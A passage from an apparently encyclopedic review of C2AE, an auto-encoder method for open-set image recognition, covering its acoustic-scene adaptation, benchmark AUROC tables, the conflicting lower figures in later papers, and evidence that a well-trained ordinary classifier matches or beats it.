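Even with that knowledge, openness is a poor guide to the share of unknown images, because it counts classes, not images. With six known and four unknown classes, openness is 13.4%, so the rule gives a $p_u$ of 0.067. If every class has the same number of test images, the true share is 40%. With the tails from the worked example, the rule sets τ at 0.266 and accepts 5% of non-matches, while using the true share would set τ at 0.210 and accept 1.7%. The rule also keeps $p_u$ below 0.5, even for a system that receives mostly unknown images.

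### Adapted C2AE for acoustic scenes

Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues removed both k-inference and the fitted threshold in *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020). Their task was to recognise where a recording was made, such as in a metro train, from the sound alone. They used the open-set development data of TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes 2019, which contains ten-second recordings from ten known classes and one class of unknowns. They converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image-like grid of sound energy by time and frequency.

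Adapted C2AE decodes each recording once, under the label that the classifier predicts. If the classifier mistakes one known class for another, the original method may accept the recording with the wrong label, while the adapted one should reject it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues count both outcomes as errors and chose the single decoding because it is faster. The change can also affect unknown recordings, although they consider it unimportant there. The original method uses the smallest of ten errors, which is never larger than the error under the predicted label, so at the same threshold a single decoding rejects at least as many unknowns and can also reject more known recordings.

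Kwiatkowska and colleagues trained the decoder to output silence, represented by zeros, when given a wrong label, instead of a recording from another class. They chose a constant target to stabilise training. They also trained the whole auto-encoder separately from the classifier, whereas C2AE uses the frozen classification encoder. They set the threshold by hand at 0.3 because they judged from Oza and Patel's results that choosing it automatically would bring little benefit.

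They compared the method with OpenMax and with a cut-off on the softmax probability, using the same classifier for all three. Without a reject option, this classifier labelled 71.5% of known recordings correctly. When training included no unknown recordings, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes | Accuracy on unknowns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cut-off 0.7 | 0.687 | 45.8% | 76.2% | 61.0% |
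| OpenMax | 0.711 | 46.7% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Adapted C2AE | 0.855 | 60.2% | 70.4% | 65.3% |

Of the three softmax cut-offs tried, 0.7 had the best average. Adding examples of unknown recordings to the classifier's training raised Adapted C2AE's average only to 66.0%.

The AUROC is the stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the hand-picked threshold. It suggests that class-conditioned reconstruction can separate known from unknown recordings without k decodings or a frozen classification encoder. But Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested on only one dataset and didn't run the original C2AE on it, so their results don't show whether these changes helped or hurt.

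## Benchmark results and the lower figures in later papers

Oza and Patel first tested C2AE's score without any threshold, in the six settings that Neal and colleagues had used for OSRCI. The digit datasets MNIST and SVHN and the photographs of CIFAR10 each provide six known classes and four unknown. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 combine four known classes from CIFAR10 with 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, has 20 known classes and 180 unknown. The AUROCs are averages over five randomized trials:

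| Setting | Softmax | OpenMax | G-OpenMax | OSRCI | C2AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.838 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.819 | 0.827 | 0.937 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.748 |

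C2AE scores highest in every setting. Its gain is small on digits, where the older methods already scored high, and large on photographs. Given one known and one unknown CIFAR10 image, OpenMax ranks the pair wrongly about 30% of the time and C2AE about 10%. On TinyImageNet, the older methods do little better than guessing.

Only the last column comes from Oza and Patel's own experiments. They copied the others from Neal and colleagues, whose baselines were weak. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found from the public code that Neal and colleagues had trained every model for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. When Vaze and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for 100 epochs, its softmax score on TinyImageNet reached 0.689. That closes about two thirds of the gap between the copied 0.577 and C2AE's 0.748, although their split of known and unknown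 classes was different.

### The face test and the ablation

AUROC doesn't test the threshold, so Oza and Patel ran a second experiment that tests it with the F-measure on LFW, a collection of face photographs. They used the 12 people with more than 50 photographs each as the known classes, with 80% of those images for training and 20% for testing. They then increased the number of unknown people from 18 to 5,705, raising openness to 93%. Many people in LFW have only one photograph, so openness rises much faster in this test than the share of unknown images does.

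Oza and Patel compared C2AE with W-SVM, Zhang and Patel's sparse-representation method (here called SROR), and DOC, a neural network trained with a sigmoid-based loss instead of softmax. To make the comparison fair, they gave W-SVM and SROR the features from C2AE's encoder, and trained the same encoder with DOC's loss. They report the results only as curves. C2AE's curve is the highest and stays fairly flat as openness grows. DOC starts above W-SVM and SROR but falls below both once openness passes 50%.

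Oza and Patel also built C2AE up in five steps on the same faces:

1. An ordinary classifier rejects an image if its highest softmax probability is below 0.5.
2. A decoder trained only on the match loss is added, and the system rejects images whose error exceeds 95% of the largest training error.
3. The decoder receives labels and the non-match loss, and the threshold comes directly from the raw match and non-match errors.
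4. Pareto curves replace the raw errors, with the assumed share of unknown images, $p_u$, fixed at 0.5.
5. $p_u$ becomes half the openness, which gives the full method.

The plain classifier performs worst. The second version does better but deteriorates quickly as openness increases, while the third stays fairly stable. Fitting the Pareto curves improves results further. Setting $p_u$ to half the openness adds only a marginal gain, which disappears at high openness, where that value is close to 0.5. C2AE's lead in the face test therefore probably depends little on knowing the openness in advance.

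Oza and Patel credit the non-match loss for the stability of the third version, but that version also has a different threshold rule. The rule in the second version depends on the largest training error, so one badly reconstructed face can make the threshold far too lenient. Comparing the two decoders by AUROC would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the rule.

### The source of the lower figures

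*Conditional Variational Capsule Network for Open Set Recognition* (Guo, Camporese and colleagues, 2021) gives much lower scores for C2AE, but no MNIST score.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2AE, 2019 figures | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.748 |
| C2AE, lower figures | 0.892 | 0.711 | 0.810 | 0.803 | 0.581 |
| OpenMax | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.576 |
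| Softmax | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |

If the lower figures are right, C2AE performs about as well as OpenMax, and slightly worse than plain softmax on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50. That would be a poor result, because the softmax and OpenMax scores again come from networks that Neal and colleagues trained briefly.

Guo and colleagues did not run C2AE themselves, because its code was no longer available. They took the scores from *Generative-Discriminative Feature Representations for Open-Set Recognition* (Perera, Morariu and colleagues, 2020). Patel co-authored that paper, so the higher and the lower figures both come from Patel's work. Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

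The same lower figures, down to the standard deviations, appear in *Class Anchor Clustering* (2021) and *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (DIAS, 2022). The DIAS paper describes most of its baseline scores as Guo and colleagues' reproductions under a common configuration. This is wrong for C2AE, whose numbers Guo and colleagues only copied, so the three tables report a single measurement.

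Perera and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results for their method, which feeds a classifier both the image and a reconstruction of it. This claim fits the lower C2AE figures better than the 2019 ones. The best scores that Guo and colleagues list for their method are 0.831 on CIFAR10 and 0.657 on TinyImageNet, both well above the lower C2AE figures and well below the 2019 ones.

One other set of results that Guo and colleagues attribute to the same source is much kinder to C2AE. In this test all ten CIFAR10 classes are known, and the unknown images come from two other collections, ImageNet and LSUN, either cropped or shrunk to CIFAR10's size. The scores are F-measures averaged over the ten known classes and the unknown class:

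| Unknown images | Softmax | OpenMax | CROSR | C2AE | Guo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cropped | 0.639 | 0.660 | 0.721 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet, resized | 0.653 | 0.684 | 0.735 | 0.826 | 0.834 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.868 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.749 | 0.801 | 0.882 |

C2AE's F-measure is at least 0.12 higher than OpenMax's in every comparison here. The F-measure depends on the threshold, so some of this lead may come from better thresholds rather than a better score. Unknown images from another collection can also differ from CIFAR10 in ways unrelated to class, such as sharpness or framing, and these differences may affect the pixel-by-pixel error.

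### How much the class splits can explain

The scores depend considerably on the class split, meaning which classes are treated as known and which as unknown. Guo and colleagues cite AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.87 on different splits of CIFAR10, so they use the splits that Neal and colleagues published. Oza and Patel followed Neal and colleagues' protocol but say only that they sampled their classes randomly, so their splits may have been different.

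An easy split can raise a score considerably. In a supplementary experiment, Perera and colleagues treated CIFAR10's animal classes as known and its other classes, such as trucks and ships, as unknown. Their method scored between 0.874 and 0.899, depending on how they weighted its two losses, but averaged at most 0.831 on the usual splits. C2AE's 2019 average of 0.895 is about what this later method scored on one split where the unknown classes look very different from the known ones.

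Other methods also lost ground on Neal and colleagues' splits. For *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, the researchers reran two of them. PROSER trains with placeholders for unknown classes. ARPL+CS learns points that represent everything outside each class and adds artificial confusing examples. The originally reported scores below are those that Vaze and colleagues list:

| Method | CIFAR10, original | CIFAR10, Neal's splits | TinyImageNet, original | TinyImageNet, Neal's splits |
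|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2AE | 0.895 | 0.711 | 0.748 | 0.581 |
| PROSER | 0.891 | 0.801 | 0.693 | 0.684 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.910 | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.710 |

On CIFAR10, the scores of PROSER and ARPL+CS each fell by about 0.09, while C2AE's fell by 0.18. On TinyImageNet, C2AE's drop was more than twice that of ARPL+CS. The reruns may have changed more than the class splits. PROSER, for example, used a different network, so even the drops of 0.09 can't be attributed entirely to the change of classes.

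The reported standard deviations also suggest that different class splits don't fully explain the lower figures. C2AE's standard deviation on CIFAR10 is 0.008 in both the 2019 figures and the lower ones, compared with about 0.03 for the methods in Neal and colleagues' tests. If C2AE's score really varies so little from trial to trial, a new draw of classes should move the average by about 0.01, but the gap is 0.18. That is also wider than the whole range of 0.10 that Guo and colleagues cite. Different splits could account for some of the gap, but these papers don't explain the rest.

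According to Guo and colleagues, Perera and colleagues selected from vehicle classes for CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 instead of choosing purely at random, which had a large effect on the results. Guo and colleagues therefore leave out the scores of Perera and colleagues' own method, which *Class Anchor Clustering* gives as 0.928 and 0.926, but keep the C2AE scores from Perera and colleagues' paper. If those scores used the same selection, they aren't comparable with the rest of the table either.

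### Which figures later papers use

Both sets of figures remain in use. The OpenHybrid paper, Vaze and colleagues and *Open Set Recognition using Vision Transformer with an Additional Detection Head* (2022) all repeat the 2019 scores. *A novel network training approach for open set image recognition* (2021) names C2AE as a close competitor to its own method on several datasets. Mixing the two sets gives strange rankings. For example, DIAS has the best CIFAR10 score in its own comparison, an AUROC of 0.850, but a reader who compared that with the 2019 figures would conclude that C2AE had scored higher three years earlier.

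Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, also reprint the 2019 figures, marked as the best that the original paper reported. But they give OpenMax 0.811 on CIFAR instead of 0.695, which cuts C2AE's lead there from 0.20 to 0.08. They also test a very simple method that scores an image by the distance between its features in a trained classifier and those of the nearest training image. It reaches 0.801 on CIFAR and 0.692 on TinyImageNet, clearly below C2AE's 2019 figures but clearly above the lower ones.

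For other experiments, Kong and Ramanan trained their own version of C2AE on features from their classification networks. They describe it as an additional classifier over those features that uses reconstruction errors. The original C2AE reconstructs pixels and uses the errors only for rejection, so scores for the *OpenGAN* version can't show which figures for the original are correct.

All of these papers use C2AE as a baseline. Salehi et al. describe it in a survey. Kapka, Kwiatkowska et al., Nunes et al., and Yan et al. adapted it to sound or aerial images. None of those adaptations repeats the six original tests.

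### A well-trained ordinary classifier

Even if the 2019 figures are correct, they no longer show an advantage over the simplest approach. Vaze and colleagues took an ordinary classifier with the small network common in this field, and trained it with standard methods from image recognition: 600 epochs, a better learning-rate schedule, stronger random changes to the training images and, on TinyImageNet, heavily softened labels. They then scored images either by the highest softmax probability or by the largest activation before softmax:

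| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2AE, 2019 figures | 0.989 | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.748 |
| Softmax, better training | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Largest activation, better training | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |

Scoring by the largest activation outperforms C2AE in all six settings, and scoring by softmax outperforms it in all but MNIST. Neither score uses a decoder, so each needs only one pass through the network, while C2AE has to decode once for every known class.

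On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues scored images by the largest activation and got an AUROC of 0.696 after 100 epochs. Training for 200 epochs with a better learning-rate schedule raised it to 0.748, the same as C2AE's figure. Stronger image augmentation and longer training brought it to 0.782, and label smoothing and learning-rate warmup brought it to 0.830. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2% over the same steps. Across several methods and datasets, the correlation between known-class accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

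Their explanation is that training pushes the features of known images much further from zero than those of unfamiliar images. The largest activation reflects this difference in size, but softmax discards much of it. Accuracy and AUROC are less closely related across very different kinds of network. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, the correlation across network types was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

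This comparison has two limitations. Vaze and colleagues tested their classifier on the class splits from the ARPL+CS paper. ARPL+CS did much worse when rerun on Neal and colleagues' splits, and the classifier might too. Vaze and colleagues also didn't retrain C2AE. Its first stage is an ordinary classifier, so the training they used for their own classifier could improve C2AE's encoder, but a better classifier might also discard more of the detail that the decoder needs.

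Vaze and colleagues did retrain OSRCI. Its CIFAR10 score rose from 0.699 to 0.872, which suggests that weak training had lowered many of the scores in the older literature. But plain softmax with comparable training scored 0.901, so OSRCI's generated images no longer gave it an advantage. When they trained OpenHybrid under their own conditions, it scored well below its published results, probably because the original training used ten times as many epochs and much larger batches. C2AE is therefore not the only method whose published scores other researchers have had trouble matching.

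Vaze and colleagues doubt that the six settings measure recognition of new classes. In CIFAR+10, for example, a network trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks might have to reject bees and porcupines, which it could do from colour or texture without having learned what separates one class from another. Their replacement, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, uses bird species, car models, aircraft variants and ImageNet classes, and grades the unknown classes by similarity to the known ones. On ImageNet, choosing similar unknown classes lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06, while raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006. Vaze and colleagues tested the largest-activation score and a version of ARPL on the new benchmark, but not C2AE.
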